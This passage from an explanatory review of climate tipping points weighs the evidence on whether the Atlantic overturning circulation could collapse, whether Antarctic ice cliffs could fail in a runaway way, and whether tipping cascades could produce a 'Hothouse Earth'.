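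The method gave inaccurate dates for most stretches of the simulation, but it did well on those where variance and correlation both rose. Because both rise in the real record, van Westen and colleagues allowed in 2024 that the estimate of 2025 to 2095 "could be accurate". That defence relies on the rise in variance, part of which comes from the way HadISST fills gaps in its data. And over the simulation as a whole, variance and correlation fell as the collapse approached.

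An earlier test in a different climate model found a more encouraging signal. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) reported up to 250 years' warning. But the signal emerged only after about 550 years of monitoring, and the real temperature record is less than a third as long.

Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra proposed a more physically based indicator, the amount of fresh water the overturning carries into the Atlantic across latitude 34° S. A negative value means that the overturning brings in salt on balance, so a slowdown would make the Atlantic fresher, which would slow the overturning further. In their simulation, the indicator reached a minimum about 25 years before the collapse. Reconstructions of the real ocean show that it has been negative and falling over the past 40 years. They concluded from this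 that the AMOC was "on course to tipping", but they could not say when the indicator would reach its minimum.

Two years later, van Westen and Dijkstra, who co-wrote the 2024 article, supported using this indicator only for an ocean close to equilibrium. In *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (2026), they and Börner write that it is not useful during rapid climate change, which the Atlantic is now undergoing. The indicator's sign still suggests that the salt-advection feedback is active in the real ocean, but its downward trend is weaker evidence of an approaching threshold than the 2024 article's title implied.

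### Whether the circulation is losing stability now

Ben-Yami and colleagues criticized the predicted date of collapse. Detecting a loss of stability requires fewer assumptions than predicting a date, and some of the same researchers had earlier found that the slowing of recovery remained statistically significant after they allowed for uncertainties in the data. In *A new indicator for the AMOC strength still gives no indication* (2024), however, Reschenhofer uses annual instead of monthly values and finds no sign of an imminent collapse. But annual values give a short series, in which a real but modest trend could easily go unnoticed.

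The newest evidence can support either side. In 2021, Niklas Boers, one of Ben-Yami's co-authors, reported this early warning signal in Atlantic observations. He has since looked for it in simulations of 1850 to 2014 from 27 climate models. *No critical slowing down in the Atlantic Overturning Circulation in historical CMIP6 simulations* (Boers, 2026) reports that the signal is absent from the subpolar temperature index in every model, although it is present in the observations.

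The models include many influences on North Atlantic temperature besides the AMOC, such as winds and air pollution, and none of these produced the observed signal in the simulations. Boers therefore thinks that the signal probably comes from the AMOC, and that the real circulation may be losing stability in a way the models do not capture. Someone who trusts the models can instead conclude that the AMOC has not been losing stability and that the signal comes from something else.

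Boers's argument is effective against physical explanations that the models represent well, but less effective at excluding an artefact of changing measurements. The study also shows how hard it is to judge from one record, which is all the real Atlantic provides. A few individual model runs had signs of slowing recovery in the circulation itself, though most did not.

### A threshold that depends on the speed of warming

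The estimate of 4 °C, with a range of 1.4 to 8.0 °C, comes from the 2022 review by David Armstrong McKay and colleagues. It rests on the assumption that the present circulation becomes unstable at some level of warming, however that level is reached. Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra tested this assumption by raising carbon dioxide at different rates in one climate model.

The model's AMOC is too stable. Under pre-industrial conditions, it collapses only when about 0.5 Sv of fresh water enters the North Atlantic, roughly 65 times the present melt rate of the Greenland ice sheet. To correct this bias, all the main runs add a constant 0.45 Sv there and remove the same amount elsewhere in the ocean. This leaves the circulation working, with a strength of about 13 Sv, but close to the freshwater threshold.

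From there they raised carbon dioxide at a constant rate to about four times its pre-industrial level. This took 1,750 years at 0.5 parts per million per year, 350 years at 2.5, and 175 years at 5. The actual rise between 2015 and 2025 averaged 2.6 parts per million per year.

In the slow run, the AMOC remained stable up to 5.5 °C of warming. In the two faster runs, which used the same model and the same added fresh water, it began to collapse at 2.02 and 1.99 °C.

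The rate of warming matters because the deep ocean adjusts slowly. When warming is fast, surface water becomes lighter much sooner than the water below, until the surface water is no longer dense enough to sink. Fresh water then builds up in the top 1,000 metres, and the salt-advection feedback becomes dominant. When warming is slow, surface and deep water become lighter together. More water also evaporates from the warmer Atlantic, which leaves it saltier. Sea ice retreats, which reduces meltwater in spring and lets the ocean lose heat to the air more easily in winter.

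A five-box ocean model shows how these processes can remove the threshold. In this model, 5 °C of warming in the air over the subpolar Atlantic lowers the amount of fresh water that the AMOC can withstand from 0.486 to 0.342 Sv. With a fixed freshwater input of 0.45 Sv, the circulation collapses however slowly the air warms. Van Westen and colleagues then let each degree of ocean warming cut the freshwater input by 0.04 Sv, to represent the extra evaporation. When the air warmed by 0.01 °C a year, the subpolar ocean eventually warmed by 3.17 °C. This lowered the input to 0.32 Sv, just under the 0.342 Sv limit, and the circulation survived. When the air warmed by 0.05 °C a year, the limit fell faster than the input, and the circulation collapsed.

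This is rate-induced tipping, and van Westen and colleagues conclude that the AMOC has no specific threshold in global temperature within the range they examined. The result comes from one complex model, with one run at each speed, and it depends on how much fresh water is added. In an intermediate emissions scenario, the circulation collapsed with 0.45 Sv added but recovered with 0.18 Sv, and nobody knows which amount best corrects the model's bias. Some of the stability in the slow run may also come from its artificial starting point. The added fresh water had left the Labrador Sea, west of Greenland, too icy for the deep winter mixing that already occurs there in reality. When the ice retreated around year 800, mixing began and the AMOC gained 3 Sv.

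Faster warming does not always trigger the collapse at a lower temperature. Doubling the rate from 2.5 to 5 parts per million made almost no difference. In the standard scenarios, the collapse began at 2.19 °C under medium emissions and at 2.78 °C under high emissions, though the scenarios also differed in their mix of gases and pollution.

When carbon dioxide grew at close to its present rate, the collapse began near 2 °C, well below the usual central estimate of 4 °C. That estimate could be far too high for the current kind of warming. The slow run does not make 5.5 °C safe, because to follow it the world would have to cut the growth of carbon dioxide to a fifth of its present rate and keep it there for centuries.

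### The same emissions with different outcomes

Chance, as well as speed, can affect whether the AMOC recovers. In *Stochastic Bifurcation of the North Atlantic Circulation* (2023), Anastasia Romanou and colleagues ran a NASA climate model several times under one mid-range emissions scenario, extended beyond 2100. The runs differed only in natural variability. In some the AMOC weakened and then recovered, while in others it continued to a very weak state.

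Kopp and colleagues had this kind of result in mind when they denied that the AMOC has a single critical temperature. How common such results are remains uncertain. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt* that only one of the two models available for that scenario behaved this way, and that both belong to the same family.

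### Weak, collapsed or only temporarily weak

Other models show no threshold. Guo and colleagues used one in which the Greenland ice sheet melts as the climate warms and its meltwater enters the ocean. They warmed the simulated climate by 0.2 °C per decade, up to 10 °C in one run, and later cooled it from several levels of warming. The AMOC weakened by about 1.6 Sv per degree of warming. It fell from 17 Sv to about 6 Sv at 7 °C and about 3 Sv at 10 °C, and it recovered promptly as temperatures fell. The Greenland ice sheet, however, was still much smaller after global temperature had returned to its pre-industrial level.

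Guo and colleagues also doubled and tripled the emissions, and found that the strength of the AMOC at a given temperature hardly changed. They present this as evidence that the speed of warming has no effect. But even their standard warming rate was more than six times that of van Westen's slow run, and van Westen's two faster runs also agreed with each other. The results conflict more at around 2 °C of warming, where the circulation begins to collapse in van Westen's model but has lost only about 3 Sv in Guo's. The 0.45 Sv of added fresh water may account for much of this difference. If that correction is about right, Guo's model may be too stable, and if it is too large, van Westen's is too fragile.

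Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, compared 34 climate models after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. Ninety years later, the AMOC had weakened by 20 to 81% (54% on average) and had levelled off. In seven of the models, they also added 0.3 Sv of fresh water to the North Atlantic, and the flow weakened by 50 to 80% but did not stop in any model.

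The proposed explanation for why the Atlantic circulation persists in the models is the strong westerly winds around Antarctica, which draw deep water to the surface. An equal amount of water has to sink elsewhere, and if it stops sinking in the Atlantic, it must sink in the Pacific. A Pacific overturning did develop in 91% of the models after carbon dioxide quadrupled, but it was too weak to replace the Atlantic one. Stommel's model has no Southern Ocean, which helps explain why its circulation collapses if fresh water reduces its strength by more than half. Many of the 34 models lost more than half and then stabilised.

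Much of the apparent conflict over collapse comes from how studies define it. In their main comparison, Baker and colleagues counted a collapse only when the flow fell to zero or reversed. Others use a limit of 6 Sv or a loss of 80%, and by those standards the circulation had collapsed in the weakest of the 34 models. An *Author Correction* (2025) makes clear that Baker's team used the 6 Sv limit for its statement that a collapse this century is unlikely. The distinction may matter little to people in Europe, since Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra found that the climate effects of their simulated complete collapse resembled those in an earlier simulation where 3 to 4 Sv remained.

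A very weak flow also does not prove that the circulation has moved to a second stable state. In Guo's model, it is the far end of a gradual and reversible decline. In van Westen's model, the collapsed circulation stayed very weak for 300 years under constant greenhouse gases, but the simulation ended in 2500, so a later recovery remains possible. For this reason, van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra avoid the term "tipping point" for collapses caused by warming. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) raises the same doubt about simulated collapses in general, some of which may be temporary responses.

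### Reasons to think that the risk is understated

Most of the reassuring results come from models with a known bias. In the real South Atlantic, the overturning brings in salt, which makes the salt-advection feedback destabilising. In the average of the latest generation of climate models, it brings in fresh water instead, and is not projected to bring in salt until about 2075. The main cause of this bias is an error in simulated rainfall and evaporation over the Indian Ocean. The AMOC could therefore be stable in these models because of the bias. CANARI's *Review of the climate change impacts on ocean circulation* (2025), from a British research programme, reports concern that current models could miss a collapse.

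Most models also leave out meltwater from Greenland's ice. It currently amounts to only about 0.01 Sv, and in Guo's simulations the AMOC recovered even with much more. The omission looks less serious than the salt bias, though their effects could add up.

Another problem is that many projections stop in 2100. In van Westen's fast runs, the process that turns surface water into deep water had almost stopped about 100 years before the flow dropped below 5 Sv. A run that ended during that century would show a weakened circulation but no collapse. Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues (2025) examined longer projections in *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse in CMIP6 projections*. Under the highest emissions, the AMOC collapsed in every model, by the 6 Sv standard. Low emissions made this much less likely but did not rule it out.

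These are mostly the same generation of models that Baker and colleagues used, so the two sets of results are compatible. The flow became very weak but did not reach zero. In Guo's model, deep mixing in the Labrador Sea had also nearly ended by 4 °C, but mixing in the Nordic Seas and in newly ice-free parts of the Arctic kept some of the circulation going. The end of deep mixing in one region is therefore a bad sign, but it does not prove an irreversible collapse.

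Public accounts of this work often left out the conditions. Campaign against Climate Change's *AMOC collapse* opens with the claim that the system is "very likely to stop functioning" within the lifetimes of its readers, their children or their grandchildren. That is a reasonable summary of the highest emissions scenario, but not of the low one. In April 2026, The Independent's *Atlantic Ocean current collapse now ‘almost inevitable’* covered a study led by Valentin Portmann of the French research institute Inria, which combined observations with models and projected a slowdown of 42 to 58% by 2100. Losing half the flow would put the circulation at its threshold in Stommel's model, but in Baker's 34 models the flow fell by about half on average and then levelled off. The projected slowdown is therefore not enough to show that a collapse is inevitable.

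Some specialists have nevertheless become much more worried. Stefan Rahmstorf of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, who has studied the AMOC for decades, said that he once put the chance of a shutdown at "maybe 5%" and that it now looked like "more than 50%", according to *Atlantic current system AMOC now looks far more likely to collapse*. This is one expert's judgement rather than a calculation that others could check. But Rahmstorf also argued that a 5% risk was already too high, given the damage a shutdown would do, and that argument does not depend on a predicted date or a known threshold.

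### What 61 specialists agreed on

In June 2026, 61 specialists from 11 countries met to discuss whether the AMOC could collapse, whether it had before and whether it would. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports broad agreement that human-caused warming will weaken it. It is still unclear how fast it will weaken and with what consequences.

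Workshop participants also broadly agreed that about 20 years of direct measurements are too few to separate a human-caused trend from natural variability. The measured flow declined between 2004 and 2012 and then strengthened. Specialists had long cited two cold periods towards the end of the last ice age as cases of total collapse. Participants considered it almost certain that the circulation changed during those periods, but found the geological evidence for a complete shutdown weaker than once thought.

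The participants judged that statistical methods for detecting early warning signals are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world. They were concerned about false alarms and about relying on statistics without enough understanding of the physics. This judgment directly undercuts the 2057 forecast. It is also a reason for caution about Boers's later result, even though that result concerns a loss of stability and gives no date. The organisers recommended that modellers look for tipping points by raising carbon dioxide in their models instead of adding fresh water, because warmer air that keeps the ocean from losing heat may be a more likely trigger.

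The most contentious question was whether the AMOC has already weakened since about 1850. Estimates from sea surface temperature suggest it has lost about 3 Sv since 1950, but the participants disagreed deeply about whether the cold patch south of Greenland reliably indicates the circulation's strength. The Ditlevsens' forecast depends on the same patch. The participants considered it plausible that the circulation has more than one stable state, but disagreed about whether warming under realistic emissions can push it from one to another, and how likely that is.

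## Antarctic ice cliffs: the claim of self-perpetuating collapse

In *Status of Earth system tipping points*, Armstrong McKay, Buxton and colleagues (2025) express high confidence that the West Antarctic Ice Sheet has a tipping point and medium confidence that the AMOC has one. They put the ice sheet's threshold at roughly 1 to 3 °C of global warming. A collapse would eventually raise sea level by 3 to 5 metres. The disputed claim is that tall ice cliffs could collapse one after another, fast enough for Antarctica to add more than a metre to sea level by 2100.

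### Two ways for ice to keep retreating

Most of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet rests on rock well below sea level. Near the coast, the ice begins to float at its grounding line and continues out to sea as an ice shelf. The shelf presses against the sides of its bay and bumps on the seabed, which holds back the ice behind it.

In many places the bed gets deeper inland. If warm water thins the shelf, the glacier behind it speeds up and thins, and its grounding line retreats into deeper water. The ice there is thicker, and thicker ice flows across the grounding line much faster, so the glacier loses more ice and retreats again. Glaciologists call this marine ice-sheet instability. The retreat ends where the bed rises again, or where a new shelf grows large enough to hold the ice back. A strong shelf can also keep a grounding line steady on a bed that deepens inland, so the slope alone does not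 make retreat inevitable.

The second mechanism, marine ice-cliff instability, starts when a glacier loses its entire ice shelf and is left ending in a bare cliff. Meltwater can fill the cracks in a shelf and force them open, as it did before the Larsen B shelf broke up in 2002. Ice barely resting on the bed has about 11% of its thickness above water, so a front 800 metres thick makes a cliff nearly 90 metres high. According to the hypothesis, a cliff breaks at around that height because the weight of the ice exceeds its strength. If the ice behind is thicker, the next cliff is taller and breaks too.

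In both cases, retreat sustains itself only if the feedback gain reaches one. For ice cliffs, this means each collapse must expose another cliff tall enough to fail.

### More than a metre by 2100

In the last interglacial, a warm period about 125,000 years ago, the sea stood several metres higher than today, and Antarctica seemed to have supplied 3.6 to 7.4 metres of the rise. Robert DeConto and David Pollard's older ice-sheet model produced only about 1 metre. It also gave too small a rise for the Pliocene, about three million years ago.

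DeConto and Pollard (2016), in *Contribution of Antarctica to past and future sea-level rise*, extended an ice-sheet model to include cliff collapse and the cracking of ice shelves by meltwater. They tried four values for each of three poorly known quantities: how readily warm water melts the shelves, how far meltwater deepens cracks, and how fast cliffs can collapse. This gave 64 versions of the model. They projected the future using only the versions that matched both warm periods.

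Fifteen versions of the model met a Pliocene sea-level target of 10 to 20 metres. Their average Antarctic contribution to sea-level rise was 105 centimetres by 2100 and 15.7 metres by 2500 under very high emissions, and 11 centimetres by 2100 under very low emissions.

The figure for 2100 depended heavily on the Pliocene target. When DeConto and Pollard lowered the target to 5 to 15 metres, 29 versions of their model met it, and the average Antarctic contribution to sea level under very high emissions fell to 64 centimetres. The evidence was not enough to determine which target was right. DeConto and Pollard cautioned that their rates of ice loss were "possible envelopes of behaviour" and not predictions, but other researchers soon attached probabilities to them. One group assumed a bell-shaped distribution around the highest version of the results and calculated a 65% chance that Antarctica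 would add more than a metre to sea level by 2100.

### Whether the past requires collapsing cliffs

In *Revisiting Antarctic ice loss due to marine ice-cliff instability*, Edwards, Brandon and colleagues (2019) built a fast statistical approximation of the 2016 model, which let them try far more than 64 combinations. They also allowed for errors in the model itself and added satellite measurements from 1992 to 2017 as a third test. About half of the versions passed all three tests, with little difference between those that included cliff collapse (55%) and those that did not (51%). They concluded that cliff collapse is not needed to explain past ice loss.

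This result is weaker than it may sound, because the tests excluded so little. Once Edwards and colleagues allowed for model error, every version passed the Pliocene test, so evidence from the past could neither confirm cliff collapse nor rule it out. The reanalysis did undermine the 65% figure, since the chance of exceeding a metre fell to 36% even with cliff collapse.

DeConto, Pollard and colleagues returned to the question with an improved model in *The Paris Climate Agreement and future sea level rise from Antarctica* (2021). They ran 196 versions of the model for each climate scenario, and 109 passed their tests. They disagreed with Edwards and colleagues about the past, because their model could not lose enough ice in either warm period without the disputed processes. But their estimate of sea level rise from Antarctica by 2100 under very high emissions fell to 34 centimetres, partly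 because a revised climate simulation delayed surface melting by about 25 years.

Antarctic contribution to sea level by 2100 under very high emissions:

| Estimate | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| DeConto and Pollard, higher Pliocene target | 105 cm | 75–135 cm (one standard deviation) |
| DeConto and Pollard, lower Pliocene target | 64 cm | 15–113 cm (one standard deviation) |
| Edwards and colleagues, with cliff collapse | 79 cm | 20–157 cm (90% interval) |
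| Edwards and colleagues, without cliff collapse | 21 cm | 9–39 cm (90% interval) |
| DeConto and colleagues, with cliff collapse | 34 cm | 20–53 cm (middle 66%) |

The revised central estimate, which includes cliff collapse, falls within the earlier range, which excluded it. Disagreement about this century is now limited to the upper tail of the estimates.

The dispute about the past is over how precisely ancient sea levels are known and how much error to allow in the model. Even if one model cannot reproduce past ice losses without cliff collapse, the missing process may be something else. One candidate is seawater that pushes under the edge of the grounded ice and melts it from below. DeConto and colleagues doubted that this could explain the past losses. *Sea-level contribution from Thwaites Glacier doubles in an observation-constrained ice-sheet model* has since strengthened the case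 that it matters today. The model reproduced nearly 30 years of retreat at Thwaites, a very large West Antarctic glacier, only when it included such melting in a zone 2 to 5 kilometres wide.

New evidence from an ice core also counts against the 2016 simulation of the last interglacial, in which the Ronne and Ross ice shelves disappeared completely. If the Ronne shelf had gone, the open sea would have been much closer to Skytrain Ice Rise, at the shelf's inland edge, and much more sea salt would have landed there. Wolff, Mulvaney and colleagues (2025), in *The Ronne Ice Shelf survived the last interglacial*, found that salt levels between 126,000 and 117,000 years ago were mostly lower than today's. The core has no ice from the warmest part of the period, but they think it unlikely that the shelf vanished then and regrew in such a warm climate. This weakens the case for the fastest projections,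 but their other measurements are consistent with a partial loss of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet, so the findings offer little reassurance about the ice sheet as a whole.

### Thwaites without its ice shelf

Until 2024, every projection that included cliff collapse came from one model, which used a simple rule in which cliffs began to fail at 80 metres and, above 100 metres, ice broke off at a fixed maximum rate. In *Marine ice-cliff instability modeling shows mixed-mode ice-cliff failure*, Crawford, Benn and colleagues (2021) simulated how the ice bends and breaks in detail to derive a better rule. In their conservative version, cliffs up to 135 metres high are stable. Slightly taller cliffs fail slowly, but the rate climbs steeply with height and has no maximum.

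In *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice cliff instability*, Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues (2024) put the new rule into three ice-sheet models and removed the floating ice in front of Thwaites all at once. They used the fastest collapse rates Crawford's team had found and did not let the shelf regrow. In all three models, the ice front stayed close to where it started for the next 100 years.

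Besides the shallow bed at the present ice front, faster flow and thinning also worked against a self-perpetuating collapse. A front retreats only if ice breaks off faster than the glacier pushes forward. Cliff collapse removed at most 7 metres of ice a day, or about 2.6 kilometres a year, but losing the shelf made the glacier speed up by as much as 3 kilometres a year. The ice near the front also stretched and thinned by more than 100 metres a year. At that rate, a 150-metre cliff would sink below the critical height in about eight weeks. The original argument assumed that the ice exposed by each collapse would be as thick as it is now.

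A second experiment first forced the grounding line 50 kilometres inland, where the bed is more than a kilometre below sea level. Much of the new front was above 135 metres, and it began to retreat when the shelf disappeared but stopped within a few years. Morlighem and colleagues found that cliffs would have to collapse 25 times faster to start an unstoppable retreat.

This is good evidence against runaway cliff collapse at Thwaites this century. It is weaker evidence about later centuries, when the ice front could be much further inland. The rule may underestimate how easily cliffs collapse, as Crawford's team acknowledged, because it treats slow bending and sudden breaking as separate steps when in real ice they happen together. It also leaves out other ways icebergs break off.

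### What real glaciers have done

Nobody has seen a runaway cliff collapse in Antarctica. There is better evidence that ice cliffs have a maximum height, since the tallest today are about 100 metres. But the critical height depends on how damaged the ice is and how quickly the cliff appears. DeConto and colleagues cite estimates from 60 metres for damaged ice to more than 500 metres for flawless ice that emerges slowly.

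The main modern examples cited for self-perpetuating collapse are Jakobshavn in Greenland and Crane Glacier on the Antarctic Peninsula. Crane sped up threefold after the Larsen B shelf broke up, and a lasting 100-metre cliff formed at its front. Jakobshavn lost its shelf in the late 1990s and has since retreated more than 12 kilometres. Between 2002 and 2015, ice broke off its front at an average of 13.2 kilometres a year, but the glacier was also flowing forward at about 12 kilometres a year, so the front retreated at only around a tenth of the rate at which ice broke off. It later advanced again when the nearby ocean cooled. Jakobshavn shows that ice can break off very quickly, but this reversal makes it poor evidence that retreat sustains itself.

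A reasonable objection to treating Greenland as an upper limit is that Jakobshavn sits in a narrow fjord, where the walls and packed icebergs support the ice, while Thwaites is about 120 kilometres wide and faces open sea. However, this objection does not supply the missing observation.

Clerc, Minchew and Behn (2019), in *Marine Ice Cliff Instability Mitigated by Slow Removal of Ice Shelves*, argued that runaway cliff collapse is less likely if the ice shelf disappears slowly. Pine Island Glacier, next to Thwaites, is undergoing a serious change without a sudden shelf break-up or a cliff collapse. Its shelf has almost stopped holding back the ice, as Wells-Moran, Minchew and Riel (2026) report in *Near-total loss of buttressing stresses observed on Pine Island Ice Shelf*, and the ice has sped up by 20% in the last decade.

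### The IPCC's storyline

Cliff collapse might be very important or might not happen, so in 2021 the IPCC left it out of its main range of sea-level projections. The IPCC described it separately in a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline", an account of how events could unfold with no numerical probability attached. The storyline adds more than a metre to sea level by 2100 under high emissions, according to the passage reproduced by RealClimate (2021), a blog by climate scientists. Morlighem and colleagues note that sea-level rise in the storyline exceeds 15 metres by 2300.

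In the storyline, the extra metre comes from cliff collapse combined with early loss of ice shelves, widespread marine ice-sheet instability and faster melting in Greenland. Evidence against cliff collapse therefore makes the storyline less likely but does not rule it out. RealClimate also stresses that the omitted uncertainty could only add to sea-level rise.

For coastal planners, a separate storyline is harder to use than a single range. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity* (Kopp, 2023) reviewed how regional assessments and policy guidance had simplified earlier IPCC projections. The review influenced the 2021 format, which was meant to keep the unquantifiable part from being left out of the information planners receive. The 65% estimate is an example of the opposite error, assigning a precise probability to an untested process. A planner can avoid both errors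 by designing a sea wall for the main range and checking whether it could be raised later if the storyline began to come true. Scientists who have since worked with planners on high-end estimates focus less on cliffs and more on when the ice shelves will collapse.

### Irreversible without being abrupt

An ice sheet can pass a point of no return and still take centuries to disappear. In the 2016 model, ocean warming alone could set off self-sustaining marine ice-sheet instability in West Antarctica, but the retreat took several thousand years. The instability could also sustain itself under strong air warming, but in that case ice shelves broke up, cliffs collapsed, and the ice sheet was gone within 250 years.

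DeConto and colleagues also ran their later model with the climate held at 2020 conditions. In that run, Antarctica added 5 centimetres to sea level by 2100 and 1.34 metres by 2500, an average of about 3 millimetres a year. Under very high emissions, the rate exceeded 6 centimetres a year by 2150, about 20 times that average.

In another set of runs, the world headed for 3 °C of warming and then began removing carbon dioxide from the air. Most of the ice loss by 2500 occurred whether removal began in 2060 or 2070, with Antarctica adding 1.77 metres to sea level in the first case and 1.99 metres in the second. The results for 2100 look more like a threshold, because the ten-year delay doubled the Antarctic contribution from 8 to 17 centimetres. The ice sheet did not recover in any run, partly because the deep ocean stays warm long after carbon dioxide falls, so ice shelves cannot regrow. To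 that extent the ocean is still driving the loss, and "irreversible" here means irreversible for many centuries.

These runs include the disputed cliff physics, but the case for long-term loss does not depend on it. Armstrong McKay and colleagues report that part of West Antarctica may already be committed to collapse at today's temperatures. It is still unclear whether it has crossed the threshold. Thwaites has retreated rapidly, by 14 kilometres since the late 1990s, but this does not settle the question. *Synchronous retreat of Thwaites and Pine Island glaciers* reports that both glaciers' ice shelves lost contact with high points on the seabed at the same time in the mid-20th century, which suggests that the cause was changes in the ocean and atmosphere rather than an instability within each glacier.

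The recent Thwaites model with seawater intrusion projects that the glacier could detach from its last stabilising ridges as early as 2038, but would add only about 3 centimetres to sea level by 2100. That is double earlier projections, but far below the projected metre of sea-level rise that made the ice-cliff hypothesis well known.

The projections differ more by 2200. Most models give a few tens of centimetres of sea-level rise from Antarctica by then, even under very high emissions, according to Wolff and colleagues, while the revised cliff model gives 5.3 metres. Cliff collapse may not explain all of that gap. When Edwards and colleagues switched it off in the 2016 model, they still got about 4 metres of rise by 2200, so that model may be too sensitive to warm air. But in a comparison of 16 ice-flow models, projections also reached as much as 4.4 metres by 2300 under high emissions.

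Other processes could speed up the loss without self-perpetuating cliff collapse. *Fracture-driven weakening amplifies projected ice loss from West Antarctica* estimates that cracks in the ice could increase West Antarctica's sea-level contribution by up to 4.5 times by 2300. In *Subglacial water amplifies Antarctic contributions to sea-level rise*, different assumptions about water under the ice move the tipping date for the region around Thwaites from about 2095 to 2215. In one simulation of that region, the grounding line retreats more than 100 kilometres in ten years, around 2280. A slow, committed loss can therefore include an abrupt episode centuries after the warming that caused it.

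## Tipping cascades and the "Hothouse Earth" claim

Ice sheets, ocean currents and forests affect one another. Meltwater from Greenland can weaken the AMOC, for example, and a weaker AMOC shifts the tropical rain belts. When the tipping of one element causes another to tip, scientists call the sequence a tipping cascade. In the boldest version of this idea, a cascade could make the whole planet much hotter even after people had cut their emissions. This version became famous in 2018 as "Hothouse Earth".

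### The argument of 2018

For the past 1.2 million years the climate has swung between ice ages and warmer periods. Steffen, Rockström and colleagues (2018), in *Trajectories of the Earth System in the Anthropocene*, argued that human emissions are pushing it past the warm end of that range, and that a "planetary threshold" might lie ahead. People could hold the climate steady below the threshold with deep emissions cuts and lasting protection of forests and other carbon stores, but above it natural feedbacks would keep the planet warming whatever people did.

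Steffen and colleagues sorted tipping elements into three groups, which The Guardian's *Climate cascade* (2018) showed as tipping at roughly 1 to 3 °C, 3 to 5 °C and above 5 °C. In the proposed cascade, the first group would set off the second if it added enough warming, and the second would set off the third in the same way. Some elements could also affect each other directly. In one example, which unfolds over centuries, the loss of Greenland's ice disrupts the AMOC, heat builds up in the Southern Ocean, and East Antarctica loses ice faster.

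"Trajectories of the Earth System in the Anthropocene" puts the possible threshold at about 2 °C, a figure based on published estimates for individual tipping elements and a deliberately cautious approach to risk, rather than on a calculation. The paper "cannot exclude the risk" of a cascade even if countries meet the Paris targets, and it calls for modelling to find out whether the threshold exists. It is much less tentative about the pathway beyond the threshold, which it says "could not be reversed, steered, or substantially slowed". A hurried reader could easily assume that the threshold is equally certain.

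Part of the evidence for the "Hothouse Earth" claim was that the Earth had been much hotter in the distant past, at carbon dioxide levels that people have already reached or may reach this century. This is good evidence that a hot climate is possible at those levels, but weaker evidence that feedbacks would make the planet that hot after emissions had fallen.

Angus noted in a review that the "Hothouse Earth" paper reached the front pages, with a Guardian headline about a domino effect that "could" move the Earth into a hothouse state. That headline was a fair summary, but others announced "runaway global warming", a term that does not appear in the paper, according to Skeptical Science's *Welcome to the Pliocene*.

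### Adding up the feedbacks

Steffen and colleagues did estimate how much extra warming several carbon feedbacks would cause by 2100 if the world warmed by about 2 °C:

| Feedback | Extra warming by 2100 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker carbon uptake by land and ocean | 0.25 °C | 0.13–0.37 °C |
| Permafrost thaw | 0.09 °C | 0.04–0.16 °C |
| Dieback of northern (boreal) forests | 0.06 °C | 0.02–0.10 °C |
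| Dieback of the Amazon rainforest | 0.05 °C | 0.03–0.11 °C |
| Faster respiration by ocean bacteria | 0.02 °C | not given |
| Total | 0.47 °C | 0.24–0.66 °C |

(The upper estimates in the rows actually add up to 0.76 °C.)

More than half of the total comes from weaker carbon uptake, which by their own account has no apparent threshold.

If 2 °C of warming brings another 0.47 °C, the feedback gain is 0.47/2, or 0.235. The extra warming then causes a little more, and the total settles at 2/(1 − 0.235), or about 2.6 °C. With the highest figure of 0.76 °C, the gain is 0.38 and the total is about 3.2 °C. For the gain to reach one, these feedbacks would have to add 2 °C, more than four times the central estimate of 0.47 °C.

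The sum leaves out water vapour and melting sea ice, which also amplify warming. The World Resources Institute's *Why positive climate feedbacks are so bad* explains that all climate models already include both. Their effect is therefore already part of the 2 °C, and adding it to the sum would count it twice.

A gain of 0.24 produces amplified warming, which is worse than the emissions alone would cause but stops soon after they do. Runaway warming in the strict sense would continue until the planet resembled Venus, and nobody in this debate expects that. A warmer planet radiates more heat to space, which is the main reason the climate is stable. Hothouse Earth is an intermediate case in which the gain would exceed one for a while, as it does in the middle of the two-state model, and the planet would settle in a new state several degrees hotter.

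An average gain of 0.24 does not rule out a cascade, because the gain could be much higher at some temperatures. Suppose that several tipping elements have thresholds 0.5 °C apart, starting at 2 °C, and that each adds 0.1 °C when it tips. The first would raise warming to 2.1 °C, which is too little to tip the second, so the cascade would end there. If each added 0.5 °C, they would all tip. Whether a cascade continues depends on the warming each element adds, divided by the gap to the next threshold.

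When thresholds lie close together, a real cascade can add little warming. If three elements had thresholds at 2.00, 2.04 and 2.08 °C and each added 0.05 °C, each would trigger the next, and warming would reach 2.15 °C. In the table, permafrost and the two forests together add 0.20 °C, or 0.37 °C at the top of their ranges. Even if all three tipped at once at 2 °C, warming would stay well below the 3 °C at which the second group begins. The full set of feedbacks reaches 3 °C only with the highest estimates.

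### Beyond 2100

The best objection to this arithmetic is that it covers too short a period. Steffen and colleagues pointed out that permafrost, seafloor methane and the ice sheets may add little warming by 2100 but much more over centuries or millennia.

*The risk of a hothouse Earth trajectory*, a February 2026 commentary by Ripple, Wolf and colleagues, cites a study of the past 485 million years in which each doubling of carbon dioxide was associated with about 8 °C of warming. The usual estimate is about 3 °C, but it omits slow feedbacks such as the loss of ice sheets. Going from 3 to 8 °C requires an additional feedback gain of 1 − 3/8, or about 0.63. Gains add together, so with the carbon feedbacks the total would be about 0.86, enough to multiply the initial warming by seven. With the highest carbon estimates, the total would reach one.

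That sum is rough and probably too high. The carbon figures are for 2100, while ice sheets take thousands of years to melt, and by then the oceans would have absorbed much of the extra carbon dioxide. The 8 °C figure also comes from a correlation across very different climates, many without large ice sheets, and other influences on temperature may have contributed to it. But the sum shows that a small total for this century doesn't determine the warming over ten thousand years, and that a hothouse reached this way would arrive slowly.

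### A network of four elements

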